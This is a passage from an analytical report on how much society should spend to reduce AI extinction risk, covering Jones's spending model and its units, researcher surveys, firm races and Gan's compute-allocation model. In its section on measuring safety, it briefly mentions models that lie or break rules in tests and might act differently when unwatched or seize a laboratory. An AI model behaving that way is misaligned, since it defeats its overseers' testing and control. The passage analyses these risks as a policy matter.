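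AI could easily fail the first condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a factor representing safety measures that improve at their own pace. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is 14 percent (calculated for this report) if technology grows with the square root of time, but zero if it grows with time to the power 1.5. AI research would fit this example if working out how to control a system took years and more computing power could not speed it up.

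The third condition is hard to reconcile with competition. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post that presented Aschenbrenner's first draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. AI companies similarly fear losing to rivals. A company that gives up output for safety bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit and a less careful rival may take its customers. Growth then lets society afford more spending on safety, but nobody chooses to spend more.

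The forum post *Summary* describes a different criticism, made by the philosopher David Thorstad. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied extinction risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. If so, a society that consumed less would not necessarily be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this criticism because its hazard depends on the level of technology as well as on policy. It does so only partly, because the planner still gains safety by giving up consumption at a known rate. For AI, that rate is the effectiveness of safety spending, which the model assumes.

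The claim that stagnation is fatal is also open to some doubt, because it assumes that the hazard stays constant if technology does. People could keep improving treaties, inspections and emergency plans without inventing anything, and the hazard might then fall towards zero. Another forum post, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, examined the 2020 version and concluded that, given some strong objections, it should not change readers' views much. The later versions are more general, but whether they apply to AI still depends on facts about the hazard that lie outside the model.

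Slow growth also weakens the argument. The Kuznets curve requires people to become rich before the danger peaks, and weak links may slow growth without delaying the danger. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of life, the extra 13 percent of income in Jones and Tonetti's business-sector projection for 2060 would make the share of consumption people would give up to remove a given risk only about 15 percent larger (calculated for this report).

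## A model of optimal safety spending

The welfare models calculate how much danger is worth accepting in return for growth. In a 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that society will build advanced AI and calculates how much it should spend to make AI safer. With the baseline inputs, the optimal amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The better-known figure of at least 1 percent comes from varying those inputs.

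The published equations produce 15.8 percent, but they include the benefit of ten years of spending and the cost of only one. If the cost also covers ten years, the baseline budget falls to zero (calculated for this report). The budget becomes large again if the extinction risk is several percent instead of 1 percent, or if future generations count.

### One household, one decision

A single household stands for the whole population. It has an income y, consumes c and spends the remainder, x, on safety. At the end of one period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, AI either kills everyone or never will. The household chooses x to maximise

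u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, with c + x = y.

Here u(c) is well-being during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the well-being people can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts V to the present.

Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx).

The risk without spending is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how well the spending works.

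To choose α, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on safety. If that fraction is ξ and the period lasts T years, then αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). In the baseline ξ is one half, so each year's worth of GDP halves the remaining removable risk. The first reduces the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent and the second to 0.625 percent, but no amount of spending reduces it below 0.5 percent.

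| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending (δ₀) | 1%, once | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | 180 years' consumption | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
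| Curvature of utility (γ) | 2 | fixed |
| Discounting | 1% a year | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is the regulators' $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. This figure applies to a 40-year-old with about 40 years to live. When the danger arrives ten years later, that person has 30 years left, so Jones reduces the 180 by a quarter, to 135. Ten years of discounting reduce it further, to about 122.

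### Where 15.8 percent comes from

The household should raise its spending until the last dollar costs as much well-being now as it adds in expected future life:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Income is set to 1, and with γ at 2, the marginal value of consumption is 1/c². Putting in the baseline numbers gives

e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − x)² = 4.23(1 − x)².

The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2. It represents ten years of spending, where each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk. The next two numbers are the removable share and the starting risk. The 122 is the value of a life, and (1 − x)² accounts for consumption becoming more valuable as people give up more of it.

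With no spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so the first dollar is well worth spending. Further spending raises the left side, because the remaining risk is harder to reduce, and lowers the right side. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when x is 0.158. Spending that much lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

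Spending 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years would cost the household 1.58 years' income and remove two thirds of the removable risk. That risk is half a percent, and life is worth 122 years' consumption, so removing the risk completely is worth only 0.61 years' consumption.

The cause is a mismatch of units. In the risk function, x is a fraction of ten years' income, so one year's GDP is an x of 0.1. The value of life is in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, 122 becomes 12.2, and the equation becomes

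e^(6.93x) = 0.423(1 − x)².

Now the right side is below the left even when x is zero. The first dollar of safety spending returns 42 cents' worth of expected life, and later dollars return less, so the optimal budget is zero (all calculated for this report). The model also treats consumption and GDP as equal. Measuring the value of life against GDP of $85,000 per person would lower the first dollar's return to 28 cents.

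In the baseline described in Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP on safety cuts existential risk from AI from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That spending would cost about $85,000 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the quarter-point reduction is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than the cost.

The paper's introduction handles the units correctly. It values removing a 1 percent risk at $100,000 per person, a little over a year's income, and spreads the cost over 20 years to get 5 percent of income a year. The model does not spread the cost over years, but the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still says that the model supports spending at least 1 percent a year.

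Correcting the units divides the right side by ten. A risk of 10 percent, ten times the paper's assumption, would cancel the correction and give the published budget of 15.8 percent, while a risk of 5 percent gives 8.3 percent. The budget is zero for any risk below about 2.4 percent (calculated for this report). Surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites have median risk estimates of 5 or 10 percent, so a large budget could still be justified, but only by relying on those estimates. The paper instead presents 1 percent as a cautious assumption that is already high enough to justify a large budget.

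### How the answer moves

Jones changes the inputs one at a time. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the return on the first dollar of safety spending when cost and benefit cover the same years. Spending is worthwhile only if the return is above $1.

| Change from the baseline | Published budget, share of GDP | Return on the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% | $0.21 |
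| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Money can remove 20 percent of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Money can remove 80 percent of the risk | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
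| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

After the correction, only the last change makes spending worthwhile, with a best budget of 4.9 percent of GDP. For that change, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each life in it at twice a 40-year-old's. He says this is equivalent to tripling the value of life, but the published figure of 29.5 percent corresponds to a 3.7-fold increase, because his calculation does not subtract the ten years of waiting from future people's lives. Tripling the value would give 27.4 percent (calculated for this report).

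The best budget is smaller if safety spending is either much more or much less effective than in the baseline, which assumes that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. If it removes 80 percent, the budget falls from the published 15.8 percent to 12.5 percent, because the household needs less money to remove most of the danger. If it removes only 20 percent, the budget also falls, because the money achieves too little. The baseline is very close to the value that produces the largest budget (calculated for this report).

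Even in the published version, the budget can fall to zero quite easily. The 4.23 is the product of the risk, the removable share, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. If it falls below 1, a drop of about 4.2-fold, the first dollar is no longer worth spending. Halving two of the factors and reducing a third by a tenth is enough. With the other factors unchanged, the budget is also zero if the risk is below 0.24 percent, the removable share is below 12 percent, a life is worth less than $2.4 million, or spending a year's GDP removes less than 15 percent of the removable risk (all calculated for this report). Jones uses a simpler approximation, in which a threefold drop is enough.

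### Ten million simulations

To allow for uncertainty, Jones drew the first five inputs at random 10 million times from the ranges in the table of baseline values, with every value in a range equally likely. He then found the best budget for each draw.

| | Baseline ranges | One future generation counts | Risk of up to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
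| Runs with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with at least 1 percent of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose for the inputs. No data show that the risk is as likely to be 2 percent as 0.2 percent, or that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove nearly all of the removable risk as almost none of it. Raising the upper limit of the risk from 2 to 10 percent increased the share of runs with substantial spending from 65 to 86.5 percent. Lowering it to 0.2 percent would leave only about 18 percent of runs with any spending (calculated for this report). Jones also draws each input independently. If money helps least when the risk is greatest, high risk and effective spending occur together less often than in the simulations.

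The unit mismatch affects these results too. When costs and benefits cover the same years, about 15 percent of the baseline runs justify any spending, and about 12 percent justify spending 1 percent of GDP. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, about half of the runs justify some spending (estimated for this report by numerical integration).

Counting runs is also an awkward way to choose a budget. Each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the true inputs, but a government must choose one without knowing them. It should therefore consider the average return on a dollar across all possibilities, including unlikely ones where the return is very high. With the baseline ranges, the first dollar returns about 50 cents on average. With a risk of up to 10 percent, it returns about $2.50 (also calculated for this report).

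### A smaller budget and a different risk curve

Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or $100 billion a year, was easy to justify. Over ten years that would come to $1 trillion, or about $3,000 per American. If a life is worth $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, the programme would break even by lowering the risk 0.04 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.96 percent. The paper's baseline curve implies that it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points (calculated for this report). The programme is therefore worthwhile only if the first trillion dollars is three or four times as effective as the curve assumes.

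The curve is a poor guide to small budgets. Jones set it by judging what spending a full year's GDP would achieve, which is far more than anyone has proposed spending. The exponential form then makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the average one. Researchers who begin with the cheapest and most promising projects might achieve much more per dollar than the curve implies.

The paper contains another estimate that fits this idea. Rearranging the condition for the best budget gives

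s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life ÷ yearly consumption),

where s is the share of income spent on safety and η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. Jones considers it plausible that η is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years' consumption, s is 1.8 percent. Spreading the cost over ten years and using the same adjusted value of life as in the main model lowers it to 0.12 percent, or about $38 billion a year (calculated for this report). This is much less than 1 percent of GDP but still several hundred times the estimated world spending in 2024.

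The two approaches give very different estimates of how much the first dollars reduce risk. If η is 0.01 at every level of spending, raising the budget from $100 million to $200 million removes 0.7 percent of the risk. On the exponential curve, the same increase removes about one millionth of the risk. The simulations don't reflect this difference because they all use the same curve. Choosing between the curves requires knowing what small amounts of safety research achieve.

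### Does the budget depend on the growth forecast?

Jones takes income as given, and the baseline leaves out gains from AI. Adding them tests how much the recommended spending depends on the growth forecast.

Faster growth after the danger has passed makes survival more valuable. If a life is worth 180 years' consumption, spread over 40 years, each year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption. The figure in Jones's earlier work was 6, because he used lower consumption per person. With γ at 2, well-being is 5.5 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 4.5 now and cannot exceed 5.5, so even unlimited consumption would make survival only 22 percent more valuable. The table shows how the published budget changes if future consumption grows at different rates but the household's budget during the ten years stays the same. All its figures were calculated for this report.

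| Growth of future consumption | Best budget, γ = 2 | Best budget, log utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 18% |
| 10 percent a year | 18% | 23% |
| 30 percent a year | 18% | 30% |
| Unlimited consumption | 18% | approaches 100% |

When γ is 2, changing the disputed assumptions about bottlenecks and research loops changes the budget by about two percentage points. Switching to log utility changes it by a similar amount even without growth, because giving up a large share of consumption then hurts less. Growth matters more under log utility, which has no upper bound.

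Correcting the units does not change the conclusion when γ is 2. Even unlimited future wealth raises the return on the first dollar only from 42 to 52 cents, so spending is still not worthwhile. Under log utility, the return passes $1 once growth exceeds about 25 percent a year. A forecast of explosive growth could then raise the optimal budget from zero to a small positive amount.

Growth that arrives before the danger has a much larger effect. If incomes double before people spend money on safety, and γ is 2, a person values the rest of life at 4.4 times as many dollars as before, mostly because an extra dollar of consumption matters less. The first dollar of safety spending would then return $1.88 if the cost of safety research stayed the same, or 94 cents if it doubled along with incomes (calculated for this report). The most important part of a growth forecast is therefore its timing.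 If weak links hold growth back until after the danger arrives, people will have to pay for safety out of roughly today's incomes.

The budget in Jones's model is independent of the growth forecast because the model sets γ at 2. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. With γ at 0.5, growth of 10 percent raises the published budget from 19 to 30 percent of GDP, and the corrected return on the first dollar from 42 to 95 cents (calculated for this report).

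### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones introduces the argument with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

The comparison supports less spending than the model does. Spending 4 percent of one year's GDP on a 0.3 percent risk is equivalent to spending about 13 percent on a 1 percent risk. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3 percent of GDP a year (calculated for this report), which is close to the headline figure of 1 percent and far below 15.8 percent.

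It is also a weak guide to what people should pay. The 4 percent was mostly lost economic activity, not a budget that anyone set after weighing costs and benefits, and Jones doubts that it was the right amount. It also did not eliminate the 0.3 percent risk, since about 1.3 million Americans died anyway. A comparison should instead use the number of deaths the measures prevented.

*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) calculates the most that the country should have been willing to pay to avoid every death. Its basic formula multiplies the mortality rate, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and the years of life that a typical person has left. The full calculation gives 28 percent of one year's consumption for a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and 41 percent for a rate of 0.81 percent. A budget for AI safety must also account for the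 share of the risk that the money would remove.

People could also keep much of the benefit of Covid measures for themselves. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that those who stayed at home reduced their own risk most, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. But a country that paid to prevent extinction would protect everyone on Earth, whether or not they had contributed.

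### What people pay to avoid extinction

Regulators derive the value of a life from small risks to individuals. Multiplying that value by the whole population assumes that extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, an assumption that Lashkari and Chevalier both question. Extinction also prevents future lives, which is a reason to use a higher value, but governments and voters may not be willing to pay more.

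Chevalier looks for evidence in spending on defense against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. In 2022, NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path. Chevalier estimates that American efforts since 2015 have halved the yearly risk to the US population from about 2.4 in a million, saving roughly 4,100 expected American lives over ten years. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, that is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. A value that low would reduce Jones's budget to zero even with the published units.

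However, the asteroid figure is a price that governments paid, and they might have been willing to pay more. If a safety device saves lives for $1 million each, regulators may still value a life at more than $1 million. Chevalier explicitly assumes that further spending would have saved lives at the same low price, so that the government's decision to stop showed how little it valued them. If the next asteroid mission would have achieved much less, the value of life could be higher.

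Low spending could also be a mistake. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and 9 percent thought the agency should not do it. People may support protection in principle but find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough against a very small risk. Judging this would be harder still for AI, because nobody can predict what a future AI system will do the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

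### Who would pay

The household in Jones's model pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. Chevalier suggests that the natural way to apply this to the real world is to have each government act for its own citizens, which changes the result considerably.

Suppose the baseline effectiveness refers to world GDP, of which the United States produces about a quarter. If the country acts alone and counts only American lives, each percentage point of its GDP buys a quarter as much safety as a percentage point of world GDP. The optimal budget then falls from the published 15.8 percent of GDP to 1.5 percent, and a country with less than about 24 percent of world income would spend nothing (the 1.5 and 24 percent figures were calculated for this report). If several countries contribute, each has less reason to add more, because the others have already paid for the most valuable reductions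 in risk.

Chevalier warns that if America slowed AI development for safety, poorer countries with more to gain from fast growth might develop riskier AI and undo part of the benefit. The asteroid programme offers a little encouragement about international cooperation, because Europe launched a spacecraft to study the results of the American test. But the sums were small, and nobody gave up a commercial advantage.

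An AI company has even less reason to pay for safety than a country does. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person. That comes to $50 million for a company with 5,000 employees and $3.4 trillion for all Americans (calculated for this report). Jones told Gilson that the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each sees little benefit in slowing down alone because it expects the others to keep racing. He suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and using the revenue for safety research.

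### Rivals and the choice to slow down

In the model, each dollar spent on safety comes out of consumption and never increases the danger. Competition between AI developers complicates both assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach general AI first but has less left for making it safe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry moves faster and the danger rises.

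Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect general AI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026) that staying out would not protect them, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would kill them too. Taking part at least gives them a chance of winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but can raise or lower the danger depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. With few competitors, firms may use some of the extra resources for safety. A subsidy to AI companies could therefore raise the danger, contrary to Jones's risk curve, unless the government can make sure that the companies spend it on safety. Firms can also gain from a credible promise to go slowly, since rivals then have less reason to hurry. Such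 a promise may reduce the danger at little direct cost, but Jones's model doesn't include it.

Competition does not always prevent restraint. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), two firms approach a level of capability that would be safe only after enough safety progress. They race indefinitely if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high. Slowing down together is harder if each firm can hide how capable its AI is. In practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work over time.

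Slowing AI down is a safety measure, and perhaps the most important one. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that it is the only currently known method for dealing with the risk from superintelligent AI, and that society won't use it because AI is too valuable. Lashkari notes that Jones's model treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, although most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If safety requires slowing down, the growth forecast matters directly, even with γ at 2, because it determines how much growth people would give up as well as how valuable the future is.

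*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice inside a single AI laboratory. At the start, half of the laboratory's computing power goes to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The laboratory can take more computing power for safety from either of the other two uses. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of AI arrives, but it also delays better products and keeps existing dangerous systems in use for longer.

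The better source of extra computing power for safety, customers or capability research, depends largely on whether customers could use the chips that become free once development is complete. If they could, delaying development would lose a lot of value, so the computing power should usually come from customers. But one laboratory's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power going to uses other than paying customers. With that much already in research, Gan finds that taking the extra from capability research would lose less value, even if customers could use every chip freed when development ends.

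The timing of spending matters too. In Gan's baseline, safety research should take a larger share early, relative to what customers receive, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. In Jones's model, a dollar spent in the tenth year reduces the risk as much as one spent in the first. Jones's model also doesn't include learning. Lashkari suggests a version in which people learn more about the danger as they develop AI and adjust their spending accordingly. A government could then start with a modest programme, measure what it achieves, and expand it if the results are good.

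## Evidence on the size of the risk and the effect of spending

A government that expands a safety programme when the results are good needs an initial estimate of the risk and a way to tell whether the results are good. Surveys and forecasting contests have produced many estimates of the risk, but they differ by more than a factor of ten. There is hardly any evidence on how much a given amount of safety work reduces the risk.

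### The survey behind the 5 percent

The estimates of 5 or 10 percent that Jones cites come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

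| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among people asked only about loss of control. Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged. Respondents were probably expressing a rough level of concern rather than working through separate scenarios. Grace and colleagues also describe an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the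 researchers gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, as critics often suspect, but this probably did not inflate the median much. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95 percent of those who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times gave the same median, 5 percent. However, people who have hardly thought about a subject have little basis for putting a probability on it.

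The survey question differs from the risk in Jones's model in several ways. Jones multiplies the risk by the value of the lives lost, but the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, which might leave people alive. If half of the 5 percent is disempowerment without mass death, the extinction risk is 2.5 percent, barely above the 2.4 percent at which the corrected model starts to recommend spending. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5 percent per decade, which is too little to justify any spending in that model (calculated for this report).

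Other differences make the survey figure too low. Respondents presumably allowed for the safety work they expect to happen, while Jones's model requires the risk without that work. A planner who gave every answer equal weight would also use the mean, 16.2 percent, which would raise the corrected budget from about 8 to 21 percent of GDP (also calculated here). A minority of very high answers raises the mean, and there is no agreed rule for how much weight to give them.

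### Forecasters, specialists and audiences

Superforecasters estimate a much lower risk from AI than AI specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that included both groups and ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 12 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Growiec and Prettner use a 0.38 percent chance of extinction to represent the superforecasters' view. In Jones's corrected model, recommended spending is zero at 0.38 percent and very high at 5 percent, so the budget depends on which group a government believes.

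The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed, according to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The disagreement does not seem to arise because sceptics expect slower progress. In a later panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

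Neither group has a track record on questions like extinction, and forecasters could not be rewarded for correctly predicting that everyone would die. AI researchers have also revised their forecasts of progress sharply. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Those surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert on a 2025 panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Dangers that depend on AI's capabilities may therefore arrive sooner than respondents assumed, though the revisions are weaker evidence about how likely those dangers are.

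Estimates from well-known individuals are harder still to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10 to 99.9 percent and notes that many of the people quoted give no time limit and mean different things by "doom". It gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while Growiec and Prettner give it as about 50 percent.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5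 percent beforehand, three times the average among AI researchers. The organisers adapted the first question in the table, adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank space, so self-selection may not account for the whole difference.

These numbers show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, but they are not reliable enough to choose between spending nothing and spending 8 percent of GDP. AI Impacts recommends treating them as rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis, and advises against acting on the exact figures. Asking about risk and AI progress together would be an improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does this in many of its questions, by asking how likely a harm is under a specified scenario for AI progress. A modeller could match those answers to a growth path, which is impossible with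 a single overall probability.

### Why nobody has measured the risk removed

AI researchers favour more safety work but are less sure what it can achieve. In the 2023 survey, 70 percent thought society should give safety research higher priority. Making AI pursue what people actually want was harder than other problems in AI, according to 57 percent, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on the others.

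A direct measurement of a safety programme's effect would compare the number of catastrophes with and without it. But no AI catastrophe has happened, and even a long period without one would provide little evidence about small risks. Establishing with 95 percent confidence that the monthly risk was below 0.1 percent would take about 250 years without a catastrophe, with the technology unchanged throughout (calculated for this report). Aviation regulators can set much stricter limits because they have records of millions of flights and can test the parts that fail.

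Minor accidents are common enough to count. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the cost of accidents falls as developers train a model on more safety data, according to

avoidable accident cost = b/n^β,

where n is the amount of data, b is the cost at the starting amount and β measures how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, a thousand times as much data reduces the avoidable cost 32-fold. If β is 0.1, it only halves the cost (both values are illustrative). Tsoy applies the formula to errors such as toxic language or bad legal advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. A system that rarely insults customers could still be dangerous if it gained control of a laboratory.

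Test scores have a similar limitation. Developers can measure how often a model lies or breaks rules in staged situations, and whether training reduces the rate. To estimate how much that reduction lowers extinction risk, they would need to know how a far more capable model would behave outside the test, including when it could tell that it was no longer being watched.

Funders can also divide the cost of a training programme by the number of researchers it produces. This gives a price for research effort, but programmes with the same cost per researcher could differ greatly in how much protection they provide. Safety research effort is also hard to measure, because much research makes AI both safer and more capable. In its policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from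 capabilities research.

### Gan's model of safety research

Gan makes this unknown the centre of a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous:

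monthly hazard = (danger of using the current model + danger of making it more capable) × e^(−S).

Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, S grows each month by

0.086 × a × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)),

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety. The unknown productivity of safety research is a, which equals 1 in the central case. At the usual share of 5 percent, a month's research then removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. Moving all of a laboratory's computing power to safety, a 20-fold increase, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

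In the model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the laboratory has at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. With all computing power going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, even 30 months would be too short, and no policy could keep both promises.

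Gan then constructs a policy that does keep them, as long as productivity is at least 0.69 times the central value. For the first year, all computing power goes to safety research. By then the laboratory has four times as much computing power, so it can develop AI at the original pace using an eighth of it instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research. Customers receive no computing power until development ends in month 30.

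Under the policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which the policy works. Full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance at the central productivity, so comparing the two figures slightly understates the policy's benefit. At half the central productivity, the risk at full speed would be 94 percent. Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

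Better evidence about productivity would be valuable in its own right. If a regulator could rule out any value below the central one, the smallest loss to customers under a policy of this type would fall from 13 percent of five-year service to 4.1 percent. However, at the central productivity, the less strict policy leaves a risk of 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the stricter one.

A safety measure can also raise the risk if safety research is unproductive. Gan tests a rule that gives 25 percent of computing power to safety, 7.7 percent to capability research and the rest to customers, which slows development. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer. Safety knowledge may also not carry over to later models. If half of it no longer applied when the final model arrived, Gan's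 year of learning would meet both promises only if research were more productive than in the central case.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

None of these results estimates the real danger. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent "for the sake of example", along with the 18 months of development and the judgement that regulation could lower the risk to about 40 percent. It says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

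Gan's central value for research productivity comes from the same example. For a 12-month pause at the start to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, research would have to be 8.3 percent effective a month. But the AI Futures Project was describing a policy in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and companies have to stay below a limit. Companies might respond by choosing safer but less efficient designs or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Gan credits the whole reduction to what researchers learn during a pause, so the 8.3 percent figure is based on a judgement about a different policy.

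Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and lowered the monthly ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity stayed the same. The feasibility results therefore do not require a 75 percent risk, but the reruns do not test the assumed productivity. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and 25 percent as the lower case.

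The companion paper also adds a rival country that keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk then lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of catastrophe for the world as a whole. This is because the ceiling slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up and develop highly capable AI too. Measuring safety research inside one laboratory would not capture this effect.

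In the central case, Gan also assumes that safety research is far more effective than Jones does. In Gan's scenario, the computing power that a laboratory devotes to safety over a year removes about 40 percent of later danger, not counting what researchers would have learned without it. Suppose this research cost 5 percent of all current investment in AI, or up to $80 billion. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of US GDP, and on Jones's baseline curve it would remove less than 0.1 percent of the risk (all calculated for this report). The two assumptions differ by a factor of several hundred, far more than the tenfold difference between a 1 percent risk and a 10 percent risk. Neither assumption is based on measurement, though part of the difference may be real because Gan describes a period when AI does much of the research.

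### How much the world spends now

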